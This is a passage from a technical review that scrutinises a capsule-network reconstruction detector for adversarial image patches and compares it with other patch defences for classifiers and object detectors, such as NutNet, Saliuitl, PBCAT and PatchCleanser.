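Patches that are easy to redraw are harmless if they don't fool the classifier, and most of those in the table don't. The attacker needs a patch that does both, and the fifth premise was that fooling the classifier and being easy to redraw conflict when one design has to work on thousands of images. The SVHN results show some sign of this. When the weight went from 1.5 to 2, the original capsule network's detection rate dropped from 47% to 14%, but the patches' fooling rate also fell, from 15% to 7%.

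CIFAR-10 shows much less sign of it. The strongest detector-aware patch fooled the original capsule network as often as the naive one did, 57% of the time, while the detection rate fell from 55% to 19%. Against the plain network, the patch made at $\lambda$ = 1,000 fooled the classifier on 34% of images, more often than the naive patch. The detector missed 94% of those successes, about as many as if it had flagged 5% of images at random. The main table omits this patch because its undetected success rate was 31.7%, slightly below the 35.6% for $\lambda$ = 100, but an attacker who badly wanted to avoid detection would prefer it.

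### Why the alarms went off

The second premise was that the decoder draws the scene badly after the wrong class wins. If that adds much to the error, the detector should flag successful patches more often than failed ones. The three published rates are enough to check this. Successful attacks that the detector flags make up AFR − ASR of all attacked images, so the share of failed attacks it flags is

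$$\frac{\text{ADR} - (\text{AFR} - \text{ASR})}{1 - \text{AFR}}$$

Applied to the results of Deng and colleagues, this gives the following percentages:

| Dataset and network | Naive, successful | Naive, failed | Detector-aware, successful | Detector-aware, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original capsule | 95 | 99 | 78 | 87 |
| MNIST, improved capsule | 95 | 99 | 65 | 82 |
| SVHN, original capsule | 84 | 83 | 13 | 18 |
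| SVHN, improved capsule | 60 | 61 | 31 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 24 | 34 | 21 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10, original capsule | 52 | 60 | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, improved capsule | 35 | 44 | 19 | 29 |

The detectors flagged successful patches about as often as failed ones, or less often. The same was true of the plain network on SVHN, which flagged 26% of successful naive patches and 25% of failed ones, and 25% of successful detector-aware patches and 30% of failed ones. On MNIST, the plain network flagged successful patches more often than failed ones, but only 23 patches succeeded.

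On this evidence, the alarms came mainly from the patch itself and had little to do with the wrong label. But the comparison has two flaws. If the fooling rate counts only class 0, the "failed" attacks include images that the network gave some other wrong label, and the decoder redrew those from the wrong class too. The successful and failed attacks also involve different images, and a patch may succeed more easily on photographs with plain backgrounds, which are easier to redraw.

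The short vector may explain the pattern. The decoder uses the same weights for every class, so the winning capsule can encode an image of any class, and a wrong label need not produce a wrong reconstruction. Alternatively, a patch optimised to look like class 0 may be something the class-0 capsule can partly encode. Either way, these experiments give little support to the idea that an image of one class looks wrong when reconstructed as another, which is what made class-conditional reconstruction attractive.

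If the detector responds to the patch itself, it should also flag a harmless sticker, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this. When Brown and colleagues measured how well their patch fooled classifiers, they used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control. A similar control here, such as a picture of a flower or a disc of random noise at the same size, would show whether the detector responds to attacks or to anything large and unfamiliar. The MNIST results suggest the latter. The original capsule network's detector flagged 98.6% of the naive patches, although only 5.2% of them produced the label 0.

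### How much effectiveness remains

Deng and colleagues conclude that the detector "retains some of its effectiveness" against detector-aware patches. They note that the undetected success rate is lower than the fooling rate in every row of the main results, so the detector stops some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They write that the two rates would be similar if the detector were useless.

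A detector that flagged images at random would miss 95% of successful attacks, and all the detectors did better than that. On CIFAR-10 they caught 17% to 21% of successful attacks, about four times as many as random flagging. Each cell includes thousands of successful attacks, so chance in the selection of test images doesn't explain the difference. The conclusion is therefore correct as worded, but an attacker can still get a chosen label past both the classifier and the detector on 29% to 47% of photographs.

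On MNIST, the improved capsule network's detector missed 35% of the successful attacks. Deng and colleagues write that only about a fifth went undetected, but the rates they quote are for the original capsule network.

They also describe the result as a stark contrast with perturbations, where detectors usually stop working once the attacker knows about them, and take this as tentative support for their view that patches are easier to detect. A comparison with Qin and colleagues gives that view some support. Their capsule detector missed 66% of successful attacks on MNIST and 97% on SVHN when facing targeted detector-aware perturbations. Against patches, the two capsule networks had miss rates of 22% and 35% on MNIST, and 87% and 69% on SVHN.

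The contrast is clear on MNIST and weaker on SVHN, but the two studies also used different networks, decoders and attacks. Qin and colleagues report in their abstract that the detector-aware attack had a "much smaller success rate", and they did not describe their detector as neutralised. Testing the claim would require attacking the same network with both perturbations and patches, and Deng and colleagues report no perturbation attacks on theirs.

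Patch attacks were also much weaker than targeted perturbations at fooling the classifier. On SVHN the naive patch fooled the original capsule network on 15% of images, while targeted perturbations had fooled the capsule network of Qin and colleagues on 84%. An attacker who can barely fool the classifier will struggle to evade the detector at the same time, so the weakness of the patches may explain some of the difference in miss rates.

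### Whether the attack was strong enough

On SVHN, the plain network had the lowest undetected success rate, 2.6% for the strongest patch. Its detector missed three-quarters of the successful attacks, so the rate was low almost entirely because patches rarely fooled the classifier. Either AlexNet resists patches unusually well on SVHN, or the attack was too weak.

SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are the same size, so low resolution can't explain why naive patches fooled the plain network less often on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, where they succeeded on 31% of images. House numbers may be harder to disguise than animals and vehicles. But the attack also needed adjusting, because the optimisation was underfitting on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and Deng and colleagues had to raise the learning rate for the plain network's patches. They kept the lower rate on MNIST, where patches fooled the plain network least often.

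The detector-aware attack has a further problem, which comes from dividing the reconstruction error by the image's area. Suppose the typical error per pixel value is $e$ and the image is $n$ pixels wide and high, with three colour values per pixel. The Euclidean distance is then $e\,n\sqrt{3}$, and dividing by $n^2$ leaves

$$\frac{e\sqrt{3}}{n}$$

For the same reconstruction quality, the penalty shrinks as the image gets wider. With $e$ = 0.2, it is about 0.011 on a 32-pixel image and 0.0015 on a 224-pixel one. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty is therefore seven times weaker against the plain network than against the capsule networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and eight times weaker on MNIST. The networks' class scores may also be on different scales, which would make the weights even less comparable.

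The plain network's detection rates fell at larger values of $\lambda$ than the capsule networks' did. On CIFAR-10, the capsule detectors' rates fell below 20% at $\lambda$ = 10, but the plain network's did so only at 1,000. On SVHN, the original capsule network's rate collapsed between 1 and 2, while the plain network's stayed close to its starting level up to 10. The attack included values large enough to affect the plain network, but in that range each value was ten times the last, while the capsule networks were attacked with closely spaced values from 0.5 to 5. The plain network's worst setting may therefore lie between the values tested.

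The peak undetected success rates of two capsule networks could also be higher than the published figures, because the tested values of $\lambda$ were widely spaced. The improved network's rate on SVHN was still rising at $\lambda$ = 5, where it reached 9.8%, and the next value tested was 10. The original network's rate on CIFAR-10 was still rising at $\lambda$ = 10, where it reached 47.2%, and the next value tested was 100.

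Deng and colleagues report only one patch for each setting, so chance also affects the results. On CIFAR-10, the naive patch fooled the plain network on 31% of images and the patch made at $\lambda$ = 1 fooled it on 45%, although adding a second goal to an attack shouldn't make it better at the first. The rate was 35% at $\lambda$ = 2 and 47% at 2.5. Differences of ten points or more between neighbouring settings presumably come from the optimisation, not from $\lambda$. The improved capsule network's lead over the plain network on CIFAR-10, 29.4% undetected compared with 35.6%, is smaller than these differences and could disappear in a repeat of the experiment.

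Deng and colleagues defend their attack by pointing out that detection rates generally fall as $\lambda$ rises, and that the best detector-aware patch always had a higher undetected success rate than the naive one. The falling detection rates do show that the penalty works. The second argument is weaker, because if $\lambda$ had no effect and all fifteen patches were equally good, the best of the fourteen detector-aware patches would still beat the single naive patch 93% of the time.

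*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends two better checks. Larger changes to the image should always make the attack more successful, and very large changes should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Deng and colleagues found smaller patches less effective, which agrees with the first check. But a fooling rate of 3% on SVHN with a patch of this size doesn't show that the attack can succeed when it should. They don't report accuracy on patched images, so the second check isn't possible.

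*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a more direct test. The researcher modifies the defence so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack can't find them, it is too weak to support a claim about the original defence. The test would be especially useful for the plain network, where it could help show whether the classifier is robust or the optimisation failed. It was published two years after the patch experiments and has not yet been applied to them.

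### Test images and simulated patches

Because Deng and colleagues set the threshold on the clean test images, they couldn't check the 5% false-positive rate on new ones. This matters little by itself, because with 10,000 independent images from the same source, the rate on a fresh set would typically differ from 5% by a few tenths of a percentage point.

They also deliberately optimised the patches on the test images to make the attack as strong as possible. A real attacker would have to use other images and might do slightly worse. The effect makes the detector look worse than it is, but it is probably small because a single patch can't adapt to thousands of images individually. It doesn't make up for an optimisation that may have stopped short of the best patch.

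The patches were tested only digitally. Deng and colleagues argue that results for digital patches plausibly carry over to physical ones, since attackers usually design physical patches on a computer first. But Brown and colleagues' printed sticker only had to keep producing the wrong label, while a detector-aware patch must also keep its low reconstruction error after printing. A printer that shifts the colours might raise the error and help the detector. Camera blur could instead help the attacker, because these decoders reconstruct blurred images more easily. The simulation varied the patch's position, rotation and size, but did not test printing or blur.

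Another discrepancy affects only the description of the plain network, whose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 80.1% in the text but 80.81% in the table. The text also gives its lead over the improved capsule network as 4.6 points, which matches the table's figure.

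## Real objects, larger images and current patch defences

Deng and colleagues digitally pasted patches onto small images with one label each. A car's camera takes large photographs of whole streets, and a printed patch may cover only a few per cent of each one. Nobody seems to have published a test of a capsule detector under such conditions. The closest evidence comes from photographs of printed patches and from defences for object detectors, which label each object separately.

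### From pasted patches to printed ones

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, a dataset of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. They designed each patch to make one of three object detectors report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers used their phones to photograph the patches, which were about 25 cm across, in public places. The patch usually covers about 2% of the photograph.

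They also used software to paste the same patches into ordinary photographs. The table shows how often each patch fooled the object detector it was made for. The first number is the percentage of images in which the object detector reported the attacker's chosen object at the patch, and the second is the percentage in which it reported any object there. "Small" means less than 10% of the image.

| Object detector | All, pasted | All, photographed | Small, pasted | Small, photographed |
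|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 / 89 | 17 / 43 | 7 / 80 | 15 / 41 |
| SSD | 23 / 70 | 6 / 20 | 3 / 53 | 1 / 14 |
| RetinaNet | 39 / 78 | 3 / 29 | 5 / 61 | 1 / 27 |

The first two columns show that targeted attacks succeeded much less often with printed and photographed patches than with pasted ones, mostly because the photographed patches were smaller. 94% of them were small, compared with about a third of the pasted ones, and small patches rarely produced the chosen object even when pasted. Printing and photographing probably weakened the attack too, since the share of small patches that produced any false object fell by about half or more. That comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the pasted patches covered at least 5% of the image.

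Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured some of these effects more systematically in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They printed 30 kinds of patches meant to hide a person and took 540 pictures at different distances, angles and light levels. They scored the object detector by its average precision (AP), which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct. Without a defence, AP rose from about 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on to the patch.

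Li, Zhu and colleagues argue in *PBCAT* that digital tests of a defence are sufficient because printing errors and changing light make physical attacks weaker. That is reasonable for a defence that only has to resist the patch, but less convincing for one that also has to recognise normal images, because physical conditions change those too. Zheng and colleagues tested a defence called PAD, which blackens regions that seem out of place. It was among the best in their digital tests, but many other defences did better on photographs because PAD tended to mistake people for patches.

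### Noise and darkness in clean images

A change in the camera or the light can make the capsule detector's threshold wrong. Suppose clean daytime images have a mean squared error of 0.01 and the threshold is 0.02, as in the earlier invented example. At night, the camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. If the decoder smooths the noise away, the noise adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the error everywhere. The average clean image then has an error of 0.02, equal to the threshold, so about half of clean images set off the alarm.

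Resetting the threshold on night images solves this. All the errors rise by 0.01, so the new threshold is 0.03, and the patch must cover

$$\frac{0.03-0.02}{0.11-0.02} \approx 11\%$$

of the image to trigger the alarm, the same as by day. But if the system uses the night threshold all the time, a daytime patch must cover 22%. Noise therefore does little harm if it is constant and the threshold allows for it. The harm comes from noise that varies from image to image.

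Darkness can have the opposite effect. If dim light halves every pixel value and the decoder's output halves too, all squared errors fall to a quarter, to 0.025 inside the patch and 0.0025 elsewhere. With the daytime threshold, the patch would then have to cover 78% of the image to be detected. A camera that amplifies its signal restores the contrast but also amplifies the noise, so the designer would have to measure the net effect for each camera.

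Distance also makes a patch harder to detect by reconstruction error. A patch twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, and blur removes some of the fine detail that the decoder would have failed to reproduce. The attack weakens with distance too, so the dangerous range is where the patch is still large enough to fool the classifier but too small to be detected. Nobody has measured that range for a capsule detector.

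### Reconstruction error on photographed patches

Braunegg and colleagues tested reconstruction error on their APRICOT photographs, using an autoencoder without capsules. They trained it on 32×32-pixel windows cut from ordinary photographs. They then resized each APRICOT photograph to 600×600 pixels, divided it into 32×32-pixel windows, and measured the Euclidean distance between each window and its reconstruction. They counted a window as adversarial if at least half of it lay inside the box marking the patch.

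Reconstruction error separated adversarial windows from normal ones fairly well, though the paper shows this only as a curve, with no exact figure. For comparison, it also tested how typical each window's internal code was of clean windows, which worked poorly. The paper concludes that the useful signal lies in the information the autoencoder loses. This supports the third premise of the argument for capsule detection, that a decoder struggles to draw a patch.

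The main false alarms came from foliage and other finely textured surfaces, which the autoencoder also reconstructed badly. These could be a serious problem on a road lined with trees. A 600×600 image contains 324 complete windows, and a patch covering 2% of the image has the area of about seven windows. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean windows, an image of this size with no patch would produce about sixteen false alarms, more than twice the number of windows the patch could fill.

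Nobody designed the APRICOT patches to have a low reconstruction error, so the test says nothing about an attacker who knows about the detector.

Another of their experiments bears on whether such detectors respond to attacks or just to conspicuous things. They trained an object detector to find patches as well as ordinary objects, using photographs into which they had pasted adversarial patterns. On the APRICOT photographs, it reached an AP of 94.3% for patches, compared with 93.6% when they trained it on patches of random noise instead. Shape, colour and strong texture were apparently enough to identify a patch, and the detector's most confident false alarms were mostly on colourful, highly textured objects. When they trained it only to find patches, the adversarial patterns helped much more, with an AP of 73.9% compared with 47.8% for noise.

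This gives a reason to expect that a harmless-sticker test, which the capsule experiments lacked, would go badly. The evidence is indirect, because the noise appeared in training and not in the test photographs.

### One capsule for a whole street

The network reconstructs a digit's 784 pixels from a sixteen-number pose, or 49 pixels per number. Reconstructing a 224×224 colour photograph from a pose of the same size would mean producing 150,528 pixel values, or 9,408 per number. Photographs are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but a street scene still contains far more independent detail than a digit.

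Training makes this worse for small objects, because the reconstruction loss counts every pixel equally. If a stop sign covers 2% of a photograph, the decoder reduces its loss much more by drawing the road and sky correctly than by drawing the sign correctly. Suppose an attacker changes the label and the decoder draws the wrong sign, raising the error there from 0.01 to 0.1. The error over the whole photograph rises only from 0.01 to 0.0118, so it barely reflects the mismatch between label and image that the method depends on.

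Giving the capsule network more capacity for the background would improve its reconstruction of the street, but would not increase the sign's share of the total error. Cropping the photograph to the sign first is a better option. An object detector could do this, leaving the capsule network with an image similar to the house-number images. But detection by reconstruction error was already weak on those images against informed attackers, and a patch that hides the sign from the object detector would leave nothing to crop.

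Capsule networks have also failed to scale as classifiers. According to *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, the best capsule network at the time reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of large photographs, while the best other networks exceeded 90%. Nobody had shown the original 2017 design working on ImageNet. A network with 60% accuracy mislabels 400 of every 1,000 clean images. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate would flag only 50 of the 1,000, so it would accept at least 350 wrong labels.

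The same paper offers an explanation for the poor scaling. In theory, routing builds a different tree of parts and wholes for each image, with low-level capsules sending their output to whichever object they belong to. The paper's experiments on 121 network designs found no such trees. In one network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, capsules in the second and third layers sent their output to fewer than two destinations on average, so an active capsule's route was almost fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, routing varied even less. Many capsules also stopped responding. Only about six of the 16 in the fourth layer were still active, because the training signal had become too weak to keep the others working.

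These findings are stronger evidence against using capsule routing on large images than against class-conditional reconstruction, which an ordinary convolutional network can also do. Replacing the capsule network would remove the accuracy problem, but the decoder would still have to reconstruct the whole street scene from sixteen numbers.

### Scoring the image block by block

The usual remedy for a diluted error is to stop adding it up over the whole image. Divide the image into $B$ blocks, let $e_b(x)$ be the mean squared error in block $b$, and raise an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold:

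$$\max_{1 \le b \le B} e_b(x) > \theta_B$$

A patch that fills one block contributes its full error to that block, however large the rest of the image is. But a square patch the size of one block may be centred on the corner where four blocks meet, so that each contains only a quarter of it. A square patch twice as wide as a block always fills at least one block if its sides are parallel to the grid, so using smaller blocks makes it possible to detect smaller patches.

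Scoring each block separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If the $B$ blocks of a clean image were independent and each had a false-positive rate of $q$, the rate for the whole image would be $1-(1-q)^B$. With 324 blocks, keeping this at 5% requires a rate of about 0.016% per block. Neighbouring blocks are not independent, so the exact figure will differ, but the threshold still has to be higher than almost every normal block's error. In practice, foliage, gravel and printed text may determine that threshold. Block scoring solves the problem of detecting a small patch in a large image, but it does not help distinguish a patch from something beside it that is equally hard to reconstruct.

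A designer could apply this score to a capsule network's reconstruction without retraining the network, although Deng and colleagues didn't try this. A better-developed method reconstructs each block separately. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used it in NutNet, a defence for object detectors described in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*.

NutNet divides the image into blocks about the size of the patches in known physical attacks and passes each one through the same small autoencoder. Lin and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on clean images and deliberately damaged its ability to reproduce anything else, which they call destructive training. Without this step, an autoencoder can also reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. NutNet builds a mask using two thresholds, one on the error of each region and one on the change in individual pixels. It paints the masked pixels grey and passes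 the image to the object detector.

NutNet checks whether each block of an image resembles a normal one, without checking whether the image matches its label. This makes it more like a local version of MagNet than a larger capsule detector. Omitting the class-conditional step may weaken detection only slightly, since the capsule detector's alarms seemed to come mainly from the patch itself. It also lets NutNet detect patches that hide an object, which leave no wrong label to check.

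In tests on six object detectors, NutNet raised the AP under hiding attacks from 49.3% to 72.6%. Under attacks that made detectors report objects that weren't there, it cut the AP for those false objects from 80.1% to 2.0%. It reduced performance on clean images by 0.4% and added 8% to running time. Its autoencoder has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with about a million in an earlier defence that learned to segment patches.

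Zheng and colleagues compared NutNet with eight other empirical defences, using 94 kinds of patches and eleven object detectors. Under hiding attacks, NutNet had the highest average AP, at 76.5%, compared with 30.7% for no defence, but the next two defences were within a percentage point of it. On YOLOv7, one of the newer detectors, NutNet slightly lowered AP, from 65.1% to 63.7%.

Their results also support training only on clean images. SAC, a defence that learns from example patches, reached an AP of 4.2% against one kind of patch it hadn't seen in training. After they retrained it on a wider collection that still didn't include that kind, it reached 71.3%. NutNet doesn't need example patches, but it still depends on the patch being unlike the clean blocks.

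Lin and colleagues say that NutNet resists attackers who know about it because fooling the object detector and evading the autoencoder are conflicting goals. The same argument has been made for capsule detection, but it held up poorly on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues found NutNet more vulnerable to informed attackers than DIFFender, a defence based on a randomised image generator.

### Looking for what controls the label

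SentiNet is the only earlier patch detector that Deng and colleagues knew of. It relies on a successful patch dominating the classifier's decision and still working when moved to another scene. It raises an alarm and outlines the suspicious region. SentiNet should not flag a harmless sticker, because the sticker doesn't control the label, while a reconstruction detector may flag it just for looking odd. But SentiNet might miss a patch made for one stop sign if the patch doesn't work in other scenes, and it has to compute gradients for each image.

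*Saliuitl*, a defence by Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, also looks for strong responses inside the network, but avoids relying on one threshold for what counts as strong. It sums the outputs of one early layer into a map, then marks the strong points at each of twenty thresholds. For each threshold it records four measurements, including the number of marked points and the number of clusters they form. A patch and an ordinary object may look alike at one threshold but change differently as the threshold rises. A small network trained on clean and attacked images uses these eighty numbers to decide whether to raise an alarm.

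After an alarm, Saliuitl tries to repair the image. It uses the surrounding pixels to fill in the areas with the strongest responses, then runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it lowers the threshold and fills in a larger area. It stops when the label changes or when it would have to cover half the image. Most images never reach this stage, so an ordinary object with a strong response usually stays intact.

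Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured how often each defence restored the original output after a successful attack (the recovery rate) and how often it made a correct output wrong on clean images. For single patches on ImageNet, Saliuitl had a recovery rate of 88.7% and made correct outputs wrong on 0.7% of clean images. NutNet recovered 90.9%, but its error rate on clean images was 6.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 97.4% and 0.1% for Saliuitl and 96.4% and 0.3% for NutNet.

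Saliuitl's headline claim is a recovery rate up to 97.81 percentage points higher than that of earlier defences in image classification. A gap that large means the other defence recovered less than 2.2% of the attacked images. The figure reflects how badly one defence failed in one setting, so it is weak evidence of Saliuitl's usual advantage.

The Saliuitl paper also reports attacks made with full knowledge of the defence's design. These attacks included Saliuitl's alarm score in the optimisation, with seven different weights. Avoiding detection made the patches much less effective, and the paper concludes that Saliuitl is robust. However, it reports this test only for single patches on an object detector, where Saliuitl had recovered just 59% of ordinary attacks on the same dataset. It reports no such test for image classification, where Saliuitl's results were strong. Saliuitl also takes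 longer to run with more thresholds, and with enough of them it can be slower than the certified defences.

### Training the object detector to resist

For PBCAT, Li and colleagues trained an object detector on attacked images until it learned to find objects despite the attack. The method has no alarm and doesn't repair the image. During training, they placed a patch at random on about half the objects, divided it into 64 squares, and kept the half of the squares to which the object detector was most sensitive. They also added a faint perturbation of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

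The perturbation was there to prepare the object detector for attacks that cover more than a patch. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of adversarial clothing whose pattern covers most of the wearer. Like the 3D-printed turtle, these have no separate patch to find, which makes them a hard case for reconstruction detectors. The table shows the AP for finding people when the attacker knew about the defence:

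| Training | Clean | Patch | Clothing with repeated pattern | Clothing with camouflage pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint perturbations only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The comparison also included ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which try to find and remove patches or filter their effects. None of the ten exceeded 6% against either kind of clothing. Training on patches alone was no better, at 1.6% and 0.8%. Another method that trains on faint perturbations reached 34.5% against the camouflage pattern but only 1.4% against the repeated one. Adversarial objects therefore differ from patches in more than size, and a defence that does well against one can fail against the other.

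Li and colleagues reused gradients between training steps, which kept the computation needed for training close to normal. The trained object detector needs no extra computation. They also tested it on four videos of people wearing adversarial clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames. Its main disadvantage is that it doesn't alert anyone to an attack, so an operator who wants to remove a patch from a stop sign would still need an alarm.

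### Masks and guarantees

PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers, offers a guarantee that holds for any pattern on the patch. It assumes a single patch whose maximum size the defender knows. The defender prepares a set of masks, each covering part of the image, so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

The system classifies the image once with each mask. If every mask gives the same label, it outputs that label. If one mask gives a different label, the system keeps that mask in place, adds each of the other masks in turn, and outputs the different label if it stays the same each time.

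The guarantee holds for any clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch to such an image and mask $m$ completely covers it, the label under $m$ is correct. It stays correct when the system adds a second mask, so the correct label always survives the second round. A wrong label can appear only under a mask $m'$ that leaves some of the patch visible. When the system adds $m$ to $m'$, the patch is hidden and the label becomes correct, so the system rejects the wrong one. If all the first-round labels agree, they are correct because the label under $m$ is one of them.

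Knowing how PatchCleanser works doesn't help an attacker, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what is on the patch. But the guarantee applies only to images that meet the condition, and each image needs at least one classifier pass per mask. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that PatchCleanser recovered 59.5% of single-patch attacks on ImageNet but also spoiled 57.2% of the clean images. The classifier may have performed poorly on masked images, and a competing group ran the tests. With four patches, which break the assumption, recovery fell to 6.3%.

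ObjectSeeker applies a similar idea to object detectors. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, ObjectSeeker reached an AP of 69.2% with one patch, while NutNet reached 87.4%. That test used a particular attack, though, whereas a certified defence also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Certification can also cover detection alone. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchGuard++, a 2021 method for provably detecting patch attacks. PatchGuard++ is closer to the capsule detector than PatchCleanser is because, like the capsule detector, it doesn't have to recover the correct label.

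### The capsule detector beside the others

The figures for these defences come from different tests, so they don't support a ranking. For example, NutNet came first in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that it recovered only 32% of successful single-patch attacks on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, and spoiled 15% of the clean images. Their test used a different attack, and they counted an image as recovered only if the defence restored the original output.

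| Defence | Assumes | Outputs | Tests with informed attackers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule detector | One label per image, and a decoder that draws clean images well | An alarm | On CIFAR-10, 29% and 47% of attacks succeeded undetected against the two capsule networks | Training a new classifier and decoder, then one decoder pass per image |
| NutNet | Patches unlike clean blocks and of roughly known size | An image with suspicious areas painted grey | Robust according to its designers; less so than DIFFender in a later comparison | 8% more running time |
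| Saliuitl | A convolutional network and example attacks for training | An alarm, then a repaired image and a new result | Single patches on an object detector; evading the alarm weakened the attack | More time with more thresholds |
| PBCAT | Control over the object detector's training | Detected objects, with no alarm | AP of 56% to 78% against three attacks | Training close to normal cost, with no extra work in use |
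| PatchCleanser | One patch of known maximum size | A label, with a guarantee for some images | The guarantee covers every pattern within the size limit | Many classifier passes per image |

The tests with informed attackers also differ in how much they prove. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD lost little against such attackers. They attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes the attack hard to optimise, and they attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness. A better attack might get around either obstacle. Carlini and Wagner got around a randomised detector, and the vote attack got around capsule routing. PBCAT leaves the gradients fully available to the attacker, so its results are less likely to depend on the attack failing to optimise.
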